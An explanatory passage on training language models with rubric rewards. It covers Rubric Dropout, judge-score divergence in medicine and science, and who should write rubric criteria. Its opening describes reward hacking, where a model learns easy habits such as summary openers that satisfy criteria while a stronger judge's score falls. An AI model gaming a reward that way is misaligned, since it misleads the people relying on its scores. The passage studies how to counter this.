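A model can also exploit a rubric by learning an easy habit that satisfies the same criterion every time, such as opening with a summary to look well organised. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to prevent this by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards are still comparable.

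The study tracked the problem with two judge models, one used in training and a stronger one for comparison. In ordinary training on medical rubrics, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. Late in training, dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

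The method slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points in ordinary training. Stopping the ordinary medical run at its peak would have given a better result than the dropout run's later average. But finding the peak requires regular checks by the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much as the training judge.

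Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria ask for much the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

Randomly dropping criteria does not correct a false belief. A criterion that requires the mistaken answer of 95% would apply on only about half the steps, but nothing would reward the correct answer, 2%, on the other half.

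### Who should write the criteria

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with the physicians' rubrics scored slightly lower, by 1.1 points, than one trained with rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers. The experiment didn't test whether either set of criteria was true. Rubrics written without a reference answer led to worse results, which suggests that expert knowledge helps but can come from the reference answer.

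Physicians seem to pay more attention to errors than models do when writing rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated that criteria penalising false or unwanted content carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench, compared with 8.6% in the model-written rubrics they used for training. That attention should reduce the number of missing criteria, although Farrow and colleagues found many gaps in HealthBench as well.

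Experts may also misjudge what the user wants. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a request to "improve my Spanish", where an overly literal rubric would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. The experts who write the paper's rubrics therefore read several model answers and restate the user's aim in their own words before writing any criteria.

Whoever writes the disease-test rubric has to do the calculation or have someone else check it. Choosing a physician to write it would not be enough, since many physicians believe the 95% figure too, and a judge model that has learned ordinary raters' preferences might not correct the mistake.

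That check takes less work with a rubric. Kabir and colleagues had to check each programming answer separately. If an expert confirms once that 2% is the right figure for the criterion, the result applies to every answer the model writes to that prompt.
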